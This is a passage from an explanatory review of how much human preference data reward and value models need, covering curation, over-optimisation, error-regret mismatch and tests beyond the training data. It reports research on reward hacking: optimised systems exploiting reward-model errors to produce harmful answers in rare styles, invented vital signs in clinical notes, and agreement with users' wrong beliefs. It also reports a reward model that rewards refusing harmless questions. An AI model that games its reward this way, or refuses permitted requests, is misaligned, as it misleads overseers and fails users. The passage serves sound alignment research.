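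Another possibility is that Stack Exchange votes contain too little of what the subjective tests measure. When Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on other preference datasets, its style-adjusted accuracy on the Chatbot Arena test was 64.8% with about 7,000 comparisons and 68.1% with about 800,000. The two datasets differ in more than size, so the gap can't be attributed to volume alone. Training the model on the forum data beforehand raised these figures to 66.7% and 68.9%. The forum data had therefore taught the model something useful for this test, even though its performance on the test had not improved while it trained on that data.

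The best stopping point also varied with the test. Wang and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter model choose the best of 256 chatbot answers, then tested its choices on two benchmarks that use AI judges. On AlpacaEval, whose instructions just ask for the best answer, scores peaked after 600,000 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, whose instructions also ask for concise answers, scores improved until about 10 million. When the model was tested directly on the three subjective sets, its scores levelled off at around 3 million.

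### A late drop in the loss

After about 12.6 million comparisons, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly fell. At the same moment, the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the model, briefly spiked. Training used each comparison only once, so the model could not have improved by memorising repeated examples. Wang and colleagues think it had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

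Before the drop, the loss was still falling roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow at that scale. On such a curve, going from 10 million to 12 million comparisons reduces the loss only as much as going from 1 million to 1.2 million did. A no-change rule with a reasonable tolerance could easily have ended training before 12.6 million, and extrapolating the smooth part of the curve would not have predicted the drop.

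The drop comes from one training run at one model size, and the researchers did not establish its cause. Unstable training could also produce a spike in the gradients. It is also unclear whether the drop made the model more useful, since the Arena-Hard results had stopped improving by then. The drop is good evidence that slow improvement can speed up again, but it is a weak reason to keep collecting data, because the hope of another drop could justify buying data indefinitely.

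### Better comparisons instead of more

Research on curation, the selection and correction of training data, suggests that poor labels often limit a model's performance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a dataset of 40 million comparisons from public sources, of which 26 million were kept. In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small, carefully checked starting set produced a model no better than one trained on the starting set alone. With curated data, the model kept improving as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

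The quality of the human checking strongly affected the results. In the first round of curation, the starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It reached 72.1 when they also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer should contain, and 74.2 with a full protocol that included using search engines and running code. In a separate comparison, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. These experiments cover only one round of an eight-round process, but they suggest that an hour spent checking existing judgments can improve a model more than an hour spent collecting new ones.

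The team also reversed the labels on comparisons it had discarded and added them back to the training data. The average score of its best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

The Chatbot Arena results are informative because Wang and colleagues found no benefit from extra forum data there. The best earlier open reward models agreed with visitors' choices about 64% of the time, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models reached 71% and 77%. The earlier plateau was therefore probably not the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that people's own inconsistency allows. However, some of the gain could come from overlap between public training data and public tests, and the gap between two models of the same size shows that the choice of base model matters too.

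Curation is riskier for values than for code because a test can show that a program fails, but no test can show that a judge is wrong to care more about dependents than about years of life. Much of the Skywork filtering keeps a comparison only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on verified human judgments. Suppose 70 of 100 people judging who should get a kidney weigh years of life heavily and the other 30 weigh dependents heavily. A filter trained on all their verdicts would tend to discard the minority's choices, and reversing the discarded labels would turn them into votes for the majority view. If the test data went through the same filter, the learning curve would improve because the model no longer had to predict the minority's choices. The Skywork annotation protocol includes separate guidelines for controversial comparisons, but a filter based on agreement cannot distinguish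 a careless answer from an unusual value.

Other recent results also favour selection. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a chatbot on the 10% of prompts whose possible answers differed most according to a reward model. The chatbot won 37.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. Training on all the human-labelled data peaked at 36.5%, after about 64% of the data had been used. The half-point difference is small, but the selected data cost far less to label. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a reward model trained on only 82,000 comparisons. Some paired a bad answer from a strong language model with a good one from a weaker model, because ordinary bad answers would have been too easy to recognise.

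### How the data needed grow with the number of values

People who vote on Stack Exchange mostly want a good answer to a technical question, but a model that serves a whole population has to learn many more considerations. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Im and Li (2024) derived how the amount of data must grow with the number of values. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model serves as its own value model, and its score for an answer depends on how much more probable training has made that answer.

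Im and Li represent each value as a direction in the language model's internal representation of a statement. For risk aversion, statements about playing it safe form a cluster at one end, and statements about enjoying large risks form a cluster at the other. They assume that there are K values, that all are equally common, and that their directions are at right angles. With Q training examples in each cluster, the dataset contains 2KQ examples. If the test statements come from the same clusters and some technical conditions hold, then with high probability the share of new cases that the model gets wrong is at most:

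2 × K × Q² × e^(−Q/45)

With ten values, this bound is above 100%, and therefore useless, until each cluster has about 730 examples. It then falls quickly and drops below 5% at 880. With more values, the formula gives these requirements for the same 5%:

| Number of values | Examples per cluster | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,108 | 2.2 million |

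The number of examples per cluster grows with the logarithm of the number of values. If the number of values increases a hundredfold, the number of examples per cluster rises by only about a quarter, but the total number of examples grows more than a hundredfold.

The assumption that all values are equally common matters most to anyone deciding when to stop collecting data. Suppose one consideration decides only one comparison in 10,000. A random sample would need 8.8 million comparisons to include 880 examples of it. If the model went from guessing on those comparisons to getting them all right, its accuracy on a test with the same mix of comparisons would rise by only 0.005 percentage points. The learning curve would look flat whether or not the model had learned the consideration, however much it mattered to the people it affected.

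The technical conditions also make the task unusually simple. The two clusters for a value have centres 2 units apart, and a typical example lies within about 0.07 of its own centre, so the clusters barely overlap. Each example also concerns a single value, whereas a person choosing between two kidney patients has to weigh one value against another. Learning such trade-offs could require quite a different number of examples.

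Im and Li checked their assumptions against a real language model and Anthropic's dataset of personality traits and opinions. Once they removed what all the statements had in common, the directions for different traits were nearly perpendicular. They also trained models on 1 to 16 traits at a time. As the number of traits grew, the models learned each one more slowly and test error rose almost linearly. This supports the general claim that diversity makes learning harder, but it does not directly test how many examples each value needs.

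### How much human data will developers need in the long run?

Jacob Hilton, who worked on the 2022 study of stand-in judges, set out the arguments on both sides in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022). He thought the answer should affect how developers organise their work. If they need a lot of data, they have to delegate, which requires quality control and defences against people who deliberately give bad answers. If they need only a little, they can examine every data point closely and perhaps involve the public in choosing it.

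He expects the amount to be small mainly because larger models learn from fewer examples, especially after pretraining on a huge body of text. A model that already understands what people want would need little more than an instruction to act on it. Developers could also use careful human data only in the last few rounds of training, or have models do most of the evaluation of answers.

Comparisons contain little information, which strengthens the case for relying on pretraining. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 15 million forum choices supply less than two megabytes, less than the text of a 1,000-page textbook. Most of the information a reward model uses to judge answers must come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a model only on comparisons from Stack Exchange's mathematics site. It did about as well on general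 tests as a model trained on comparisons from the whole network, scoring 83.3% instead of 84.4% on the standard benchmark RewardBench. Mathematics posts can't teach a model much about other subjects, so the comparisons probably helped it apply a general standard for good answers that it had already learned.

Hilton also gave reasons to expect that large amounts of data will still be needed. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows reward modelling, uses each piece of feedback inefficiently. There must also be some limit to how much a model can learn from one example, however large the model is. As systems take on harder and more specialised tasks, there may be more to specify about how they should behave. Methods that need less human data also carry risks, since a model may be able to exploit its evaluators more easily if it has exact information about how they work.

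Stronger pretraining does not always reduce the amount of preference data that is useful. *VaPR* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 comparisons. A weaker family of models made most of its gains with the first 3,000. Stronger models gained less from the first 3,000 but more from the larger sets, possibly because changing habits learned in pretraining takes more data.

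In the comments, one reader suggested aiming for no more than a few hundred hours of human feedback, to keep the cost of safety low. Hilton replied that systems at the time already used thousands of hours, and that developers could probably afford over a hundred times more if safety required it. The same reader objected to his describing part of the alignment problem as a matter of data quality. The reader argued that nobody can obtain perfect labels for every relevant situation, even if such labels might solve that part of the problem in theory, so researchers have to design systems that work well with the data people can provide.

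Another commenter pointed out that data do not determine how a model generalises, because many models can have the same loss on a dataset and some of them will behave badly elsewhere. Hilton answered that he had been discussing only whether the training data favour good behaviour, and that he did not want to play down robustness. For a team deciding when to stop collecting data, though, it is hard to separate the quality of the data from the robustness of the model. A pretrained model may have been trained on thousands of pages about people waiting for transplants and still give waiting time no weight when it scores two patients.

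## Why is low error on held-out judgments not enough?

Held-out error is an average over the kinds of cases that people have already judged. A system trained to maximise a reward model instead produces whatever scores highest, including cases that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in 10,000 ways, all equally likely before training. The reward model scores 9,999 of them correctly on a scale from 0 to 1, but gives the worst answer the highest score. Its average error is about 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen answers has a 90% chance of missing the mistake. But a chatbot trained until its score can go no higher would give the worst answer every time. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

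The damage depends on how hard the system optimises. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot drafts N answers and sends the one with the highest score. With 16 drafts, it will send the bad answer about once in 600 times. With 1,000 drafts the chance is about 10%, and with 10,000 it is 63%. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit on the method's regret that grows with the reward model's largest error, not its average error.

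When developers train a system against a fixed reward model, the score almost always keeps rising. True quality rises for a while and then often falls, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. More comparisons and larger reward models reduce this over-optimisation, but it has persisted. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a traffic example. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a good measure of what commuters want. But a policy that exploits this measure can serve commuters worse than ordinary drivers do, because the correlation came from ordinary driving.

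### Safe and unsafe data

Fluri and colleagues asked when a low average error guarantees a good system. They start from a data distribution, which specifies how often each case appears in the training data. A case is a situation paired with an action, such as a question and one possible answer. Someone then chooses two limits:

- ε is the highest average error allowed, as a share of the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards.
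- L is the regret that the system must stay below, on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is the worst.

A data distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to regret below L when a system maximises it. A single bad reward model within the error limit therefore makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. A Bayesian regret bound, by contrast, gives less weight to improbable reward models.

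Their first result is that if every case has some chance of appearing in the data, then for any L above zero, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. A case with probability p adds p times its own error to the average, so its error can't exceed ε/p. As ε shrinks, the reward model has to become accurate on every case, even the rarest, and the policy it scores highest becomes nearly the best under the true reward.

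The difficulty is how small ε must be. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives this sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (probability of the rarest case) × L

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The range of J is the gap between the best and worst total reward any policy can achieve, and the range of R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward for a single step. Total reward can't vary by more than the range of R divided by (1 − γ), so everything before the last two factors is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the most favourable case, the tolerated error is therefore about 0.71 times the probability of the rarest case times the tolerated regret, L. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and L is 0.1, the average error must stay below about 7 in 100 million.

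No realistic test could confirm an error that low. Even if every mistake were as large as possible, and so easiest to notice, a team would need about 42 million held-out judgments without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error was that low. That is almost three times as many comparisons as Wang and colleagues collected from Stack Exchange. People also contradict themselves so often that any real test would show apparent mistakes.

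Fluri and colleagues show that the condition is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. For example, suppose the one-in-a-million answer is worse than the best answer by a tenth of the full range. A reward model whose only error is to overrate that answer by slightly more than a tenth has an average error of just over one in 10 million. But a system that maximises the score would give that answer every time, for a regret of 0.1.

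Developers usually can't wait for an error that small, so Fluri and colleagues asked what happens when ε and L are fixed in advance. They found that a distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the cases it would produce together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then overrate those cases and stay within the error limit.

Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The reward model learns from data in which refusals score well and harmful answers score badly. But harmful answers can come in many styles, including other languages and odd formatting, and some of these styles rarely appear in the data. The reward model can overrate harmful answers in one rare style with almost no effect on its average error, and training can then steer the chatbot towards that style.

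No data distribution is safe for a task with at least 1/ε policies that each have a regret of at least L and have no cases in common. If ε is 0.01, 100 such policies are enough. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them has a share of 1% or less, wherever the team collects. If harmful answers come in 100 styles, collecting more examples of one style reduces the share of the others. The team has to get the error below 0.01, and lower still if there are more styles. Fluri and colleagues think that chatbots could easily have enough such policies to meet this condition.

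They also found an exact test for systems that optimise without restraint. A distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. But writing down the inequalities requires the true reward function, so the test works only in toy examples where researchers already know it.

### When limits on optimisation help

These results concern the worst case. Fluri and colleagues treat training as a black box and acknowledge that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. They leave open how many failures in real chatbots come from error-regret mismatch, and Fluri calls the results "weak evidence" that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

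Real training also stops long before a system has fully maximised its score. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models against a reward model. These methods raise the probability of answers that score above average, but they adjust each answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. Each training step therefore barely raises the probability of an overrated answer that the model almost never gives. Shang and colleagues prove that if a reward model is wrong only about sufficiently improbable answers, training against it for a limited time gives nearly the same result as training against the true rewards.

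The starting probability that counts as "sufficiently improbable" falls sharply as training gets longer. For one choice of the other quantities in the formula, the overrated answers can have a combined starting probability of at most about one in 1.1 million. If training lasts twice as long, the limit drops to one in 24 billion. The real limit may be looser, since the formula gives only a sufficient condition, and the proof covers a simplified model that answers a single question. The result still resolves much of the apparent conflict with Fluri and colleagues, who assume that the system reaches the policy with the highest score.

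Developers also restrain optimisation by penalising a system for moving away from its starting model. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which is zero if the trained model gives every answer with its original probability and grows as rare answers become common. Fluri and colleagues proved that with this kind of penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the trained system is better than the starting model, as long as the starting model leaves room for improvement and every case can appear in the data. But they also proved that, for a fixed error, the penalty doesn't make the data safe if every prompt has some bad answer that the starting model gives with sufficiently low probability. Language models probably meet this condition, because they concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

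The penalty works better for some kinds of error than for others. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a reward model's score as the sum of true value and error. If the two are independent and extreme values of both are exponentially rare, true value keeps rising as the penalty weakens. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than that, a system can achieve an enormous average score while staying very close to its starting model and gaining no true value.

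Suppose the starting model gives an answer that scores above t with probability 1/t². Raising the share of answers that score above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the share that score above 1,000,000 from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but produces a divergence of only 0.00015. The system could therefore get the same gain from increasingly rare and extreme errors with almost no penalty. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to the average would require a divergence of at least 50.

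Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. This is reassuring about those two models, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true value. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained system

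Researchers can test how much this matters in practice by measuring the accuracy of several reward models on held-out comparisons, using each to improve a language model, and checking whether the more accurate reward models gave better results.

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model's accuracy is a good predictor of the quality of the answers it chooses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. Each model then chose among 16 answers written by the same chatbot. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

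When Malik and colleagues trained the chatbot against 17 of the reward models, benchmark scores only roughly predicted the chatbot's quality. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, mainly because their developers had built them from a different model than the chatbot. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient.

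Later measurements support this. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and used another reward model to score the improvement. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and this improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These scores measure agreement with the scoring model, not with people. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 on one benchmark, but its reward models all had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow tends to weaken any correlation.

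Besides over-optimisation, low held-out error is not enough because accuracy depends only on whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write. If the variance of those scores falls by a factor of 1,000, the paper's lower limit on training time rises tenfold. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single accuracy figure can show which reward model is best for every system.

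Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a language model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. Under the true rewards, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer, because that answer scores above average and comes up far more often than the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score lets training move directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues used this idea to design a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores every rejected answer below the average for the language model's own answers. The measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but still not well.

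Other researchers have tried to design better tests. *R-Align* found that a score that also checks a reward model's stated reasons predicted results better than accuracy alone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores track the quality of trained systems much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Until such tests prove reliable across different systems, a team can use held-out accuracy to reject a poor reward model, but needs further evidence before relying on one that scores well.

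### Coverage instead of volume

That evidence has to come from the cases that optimisation will reach. In this context, coverage means how well the judged cases represent those that the trained system will produce. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows why it matters more than the number of judgments. For any learning method, some true reward function makes the regret at least as large, up to a constant factor, as:

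√(C × a) + R × √(C × log F / N)

N is the number of observations, F the number of candidate reward functions, R the highest possible reward, and a the error of the closest candidate. C measures how poor the coverage is. Quadrupling N halves only the second term, while cutting C to a quarter halves both.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turned coverage into a method for choosing what people should judge. They start from a cheap automated judge, correct it with a few expert labels, and then train a language model against the corrected version. They proved that:

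regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × error on the labelled cases

β is the strength of optimisation, and the error is the variance of the gap between the corrected judge's scores and the true ones. The coverage factor compares how often an answer could appear after training with how often it appears among the cases sent for labelling, and takes the largest such ratio. If an answer makes up one in 1,000 of the labelled cases but could make up half of the trained model's output, the factor is at least 500.

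To keep this factor low, Dandapanthula and colleagues estimate how common each answer could become if the true rewards were anywhere within a certain distance of the judge's scores. They choose answers for labelling in proportion to those estimates, a method they call envelope sampling. In practice, they can train a trial model against the uncorrected judge and sample from its output, with extra weight on its rarer answers. The extra weight matters when the judge overrates several kinds of bad answer to different degrees. Without it, people might mainly label the most overrated kind, and find the next only after correcting the judge's scores for the first.

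They tested this on a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes that contained invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. Such notes were rare before training. The researchers corrected the judge with eight labelled notes, drawn either from the untrained model or by envelope sampling.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Overall quality (0 to 1) |
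|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, eight ordinary notes labelled | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, eight envelope notes labelled | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original judge's completeness score rose with both methods, so a team that watched only that score would have thought both had worked. The labels and quality ratings came from a stronger language model, not from physicians, and the results average only three training runs. Still, both methods used the same number of labels, so the difference came from which notes the researchers chose.

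A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had said they believed a wrong answer. The language model was wrong on 3.1% of them, but the judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, compared with 2.1% after the same number of labels chosen by envelope sampling. Covering every answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

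The number of labels still matters once coverage is good. Dandapanthula and colleagues analysed a simple case with K separate bad answers, in which each label corrects only the answer being labelled. Even the best sampling method needs roughly K × ln K labels, or about 7,000 for 1,000 bad answers. If bad answers make up 3% of the untrained model's output, sampling from that model would take about 230,000 labels. A reward model that generalises from one bad answer to similar ones would need fewer in both cases. The guarantee for envelope sampling also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

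A team deciding whether to stop collecting data should therefore train a trial system and have people judge its output before relying on a low held-out error. The team can also adjust the reward model while the system is being trained. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that periodically retrains the reward model on the existing comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current system is likely to give. This improved results on summaries and chatbot answers, but reweighting can't supply information about answers that nobody has judged.

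The alternative is to collect new comparisons on each new version of the system and repeat the training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this process with a reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three, and some over-optimisation always remained. A team might be tempted to stop at this plateau too, while its system could still find answers that the reward model overrates.

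## How can a value model be tested on situations unlike its data?

To test a value model on new situations, a team needs to choose cases that differ from the training data in specific ways. Judgments held out at random are not enough, because they come from the same kinds of situations as the training data.

### Leaving out whole domains

The simplest method is to sort the judgments by domain, the kind of situation they concern, and keep at least one domain out of training. Suppose the kidney survey had covered patients who would gain from 5 to 40 years. The team could train its model on those who would gain up to 15 years and test it on the others. The choice between patients C and D would then reveal the model's error about years beyond the fifteenth, and the team could correct the mistake before retraining on all the data.

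In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on whole datasets held out from training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The model picked the preferred answer in 79.3% of held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but in only 61.0% of comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

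Part of that drop has nothing to do with generalisation, because even a model trained on Anthropic's data reached only 72.6% on it. The other 12 points or so came from moving to an unfamiliar dataset. The loss was almost the same in the opposite direction, even though Anthropic's dataset is over six times larger, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain it. Across all combinations of datasets and models they tried, the average loss was 5.2 points.

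A team that relies on a random held-out test can choose the wrong model. Le and colleagues compared two ways of training on labels from a weaker model. The first scored higher on HelpSteer3 (75.7% against 71.9%) but lower on Anthropic's data (54.4% against 61.0%).

These results show that the models transfer badly, but not why. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic's dataset, and the datasets also differ in their questions and in how people recorded their preferences. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. To learn what to fix, a team has to change one thing at a time, for example by testing on short answers to the same questions.

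One thing to check is how well the training comparisons are connected to the test cases. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, using 10,000 comparisons from each, and tested them all on one dataset. Two of the training sets were poorly connected to the test cases. The models trained on them separated good answers from bad ones by reasonably wide margins, but did worse than a model trained on a better-connected set.

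Testers also need to report results by domain, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. *DualEval* (2026) describes a public reward model that agreed with people on 71% of mathematics comparisons but only 57% of coding comparisons. Its average across the four domains tested was about 62%, a figure that would be of little use to a team building a coding assistant.

### Training again from scratch

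Another way to test a value model is to retrain it after changing something that shouldn't matter. A team with 10,000 judgments could split them at random, train a model on each half and compare the two models' predictions on new cases. This requires no new human judgments. If the models pick different options in 10% of cases, at least one of them must be wrong in each of those cases, so their average error is at least 5%. The team can also send those cases to human judges, since the answers aren't clear from the existing data.

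Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Two models that add a fixed amount for every year of life would both choose patient C over patient D, whichever half of the survey they learned from, because they share that mistaken assumption.

Retraining can also test whether a reward model works for training a new system. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a common set-up in which an agent and its reward function develop together. The agent acts, a judge compares clips of its behaviour, the reward function is updated using the comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated reward function. Researchers usually report this agent's final performance. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward function and used it to train a new agent from a random starting point.

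Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. When the original agent trained longer, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

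This probably happens because an agent that quickly learns to run well supplies mostly clips of good running. The reward function then learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but gets few examples of the steps between falling over and running. The original agent passed through that stage with the help of earlier versions of the reward function. A new agent has only the final version, which is unreliable in the situations where the agent starts.

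In a simpler task, an agent had to stay in one of two connected rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the comparisons placed few limits on the rewards there, and some reward functions gave it very high scores by accident. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward functions, every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging barely affected the original agents, so a team that tested only them would have missed the difference.

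These experiments used simulated judges and very simple tasks, and the effect of longer training did not appear in the room task. The test is still useful for any reward model a team plans to reuse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied it to reward functions that its method had corrected with human feedback. New agents performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair. A retraining test should therefore last at least as long as the training the team plans to do.

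### Separating a value from what usually goes with it

A held-out domain may have the same misleading patterns as the training data. If patients with more dependents have waited longer at every hospital, testing on a hospital left out of training won't show whether the model has learned to reward having dependents or waiting longer. The test has to include patients with many dependents and short waits, and patients with few dependents and long waits.

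*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a chatbot reward model, trained to score harmlessness, that gave high scores for refusing to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, not used in training, penalised the same refusals. The problem did not arise on a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing is the right response. A test of only harmful requests therefore can't distinguish a model that rewards avoiding harm from one that rewards refusal.

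Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a systematic test in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They distinguish deep values, which people endorse on reflection, from shallow preferences, such as preferring formal language. They took 11 deep values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They had a language model propose shallow preferences, then kept 20 that human raters considered shallow, neutral and widely applicable.

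Each trial starts with examples of a user's choices between AI systems. The user might always choose a system that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The language model then has to predict the user's choice between a system that avoids harm but writes informally and one that promotes justice but writes formally. Its prediction shows whether it followed the value or the writing style.

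Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 combinations of values, preferences and contexts such as healthcare and law. They tested each combination with 5, 20 and 40 examples, asking ten questions each time, for a total of 12,000 questions to each of nine language models. The models followed the value in 30% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. Rates for individual models ranged from 23% to 40%. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family.

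The number of examples made almost no difference to the rate, which was 31% with 5 examples and 30% with both 20 and 40. This is expected, because every example fits both explanations equally well. Suppose a learner initially assigns a 30% probability to the user caring about the value and 70% to the user caring about the style, and assumes that people follow their own rule nine times in ten. Forty examples that fit both explanations leave these probabilities unchanged. A single example in which the user chooses the value over the style raises the probability that they care about the value to 79%, and a second raises it to 97%.

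The 30% therefore measures which explanation the models' predictions follow when the data fit both, so it isn't an ordinary error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that a perfect link between value and style is a deliberate worst case, and that predicting a choice based on the value isn't always reasonable. They suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw figures. To check that people understood the materials, they also told participants which value a user preferred, and the participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. But those participants didn't have to infer the value from examples, so the result doesn't show that people would beat the models at the main task.

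In follow-up experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues removed the ambiguity about the task by explicitly telling the models to generalise the deep value, but the rate at which they did so rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, possibly because their reasoning often focused on surface features. The models were good at matching options to values when the values were named, so their difficulty seems to have been working out which value lay behind the examples.

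The benchmark also tested only what models infer from examples in a prompt, without any training on them, and its models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current. Later work has examined what happens when developers do train on ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then trained them on identical examples of preferences among cheeses. One specification expressed pro-American values, and the model trained on documents about it came to favour more pro-American positions. In tests on domains absent from the cheese examples, including literature, transport and art, each model generalised towards the values in its own specification. The same preference data can thus teach different values, depending on a model's earlier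 training. Developers can use this to influence generalisation, but it also means that a test result for one model may not hold for another trained on the same preference data.

Another experiment suggests that testers can't rely on common sense to decide which values to check. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow one value at a time, using 49 values adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its models. One version of the experiment used 4,000 comparisons per value. They then measured how each model's support for 66 values changed in 11,188 new scenarios where two values conflicted.

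The values' descriptions were a poor guide to the side effects of training on one value. The correlation between how similar two values' descriptions were and how much training on one affected the other was only 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted the effect better, with a correlation of 0.45, against a maximum of about 0.89 for predictions of this kind. A language model judged which value each response supported, so the exact figures depend on that judge. Still, a team that trains on honesty and tests only honesty and its close synonyms could easily miss an effect on other values.

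### Certifying an agent with a few questions

All these tests sample a model's behaviour. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, asked whether a short test could instead prove that an agent will act on a person's values in untested cases. They showed that it can if the agent always takes the best action under a fixed reward function and that function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows.

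In the kidney example, the tester's weights are 0.2 for each year gained and 0.5 for each dependent, and the agent's weights are unknown. The first question is whether the agent prefers patient A, who would gain 15 years and has no dependents, to patient B, who would gain 5 years and has two. If it does, it must value ten years more than two dependents, so it values a dependent at less than 5 years. The second question is whether it prefers patient E, who would gain 10 years and has two dependents, to patient F, who would gain 14 years and has none. The tester prefers E, by 3.0 to 2.8. An agent that agrees must value a dependent at more than 2 years.

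The tester now knows how the agent will decide many other cases. For example, the agent will choose 7 extra years over one dependent, because it counts a dependent as less than 5 years. But it might get a closer case wrong. The tester would choose 3 extra years over one dependent, because the years score 0.6 and the dependent scores 0.5, while an agent that counts a dependent as 4 years would choose the dependent. If such cases can arise, the tester has to ask about one. An agent that answers correctly must count a dependent as less than 3 years, which makes the question about A and B redundant.

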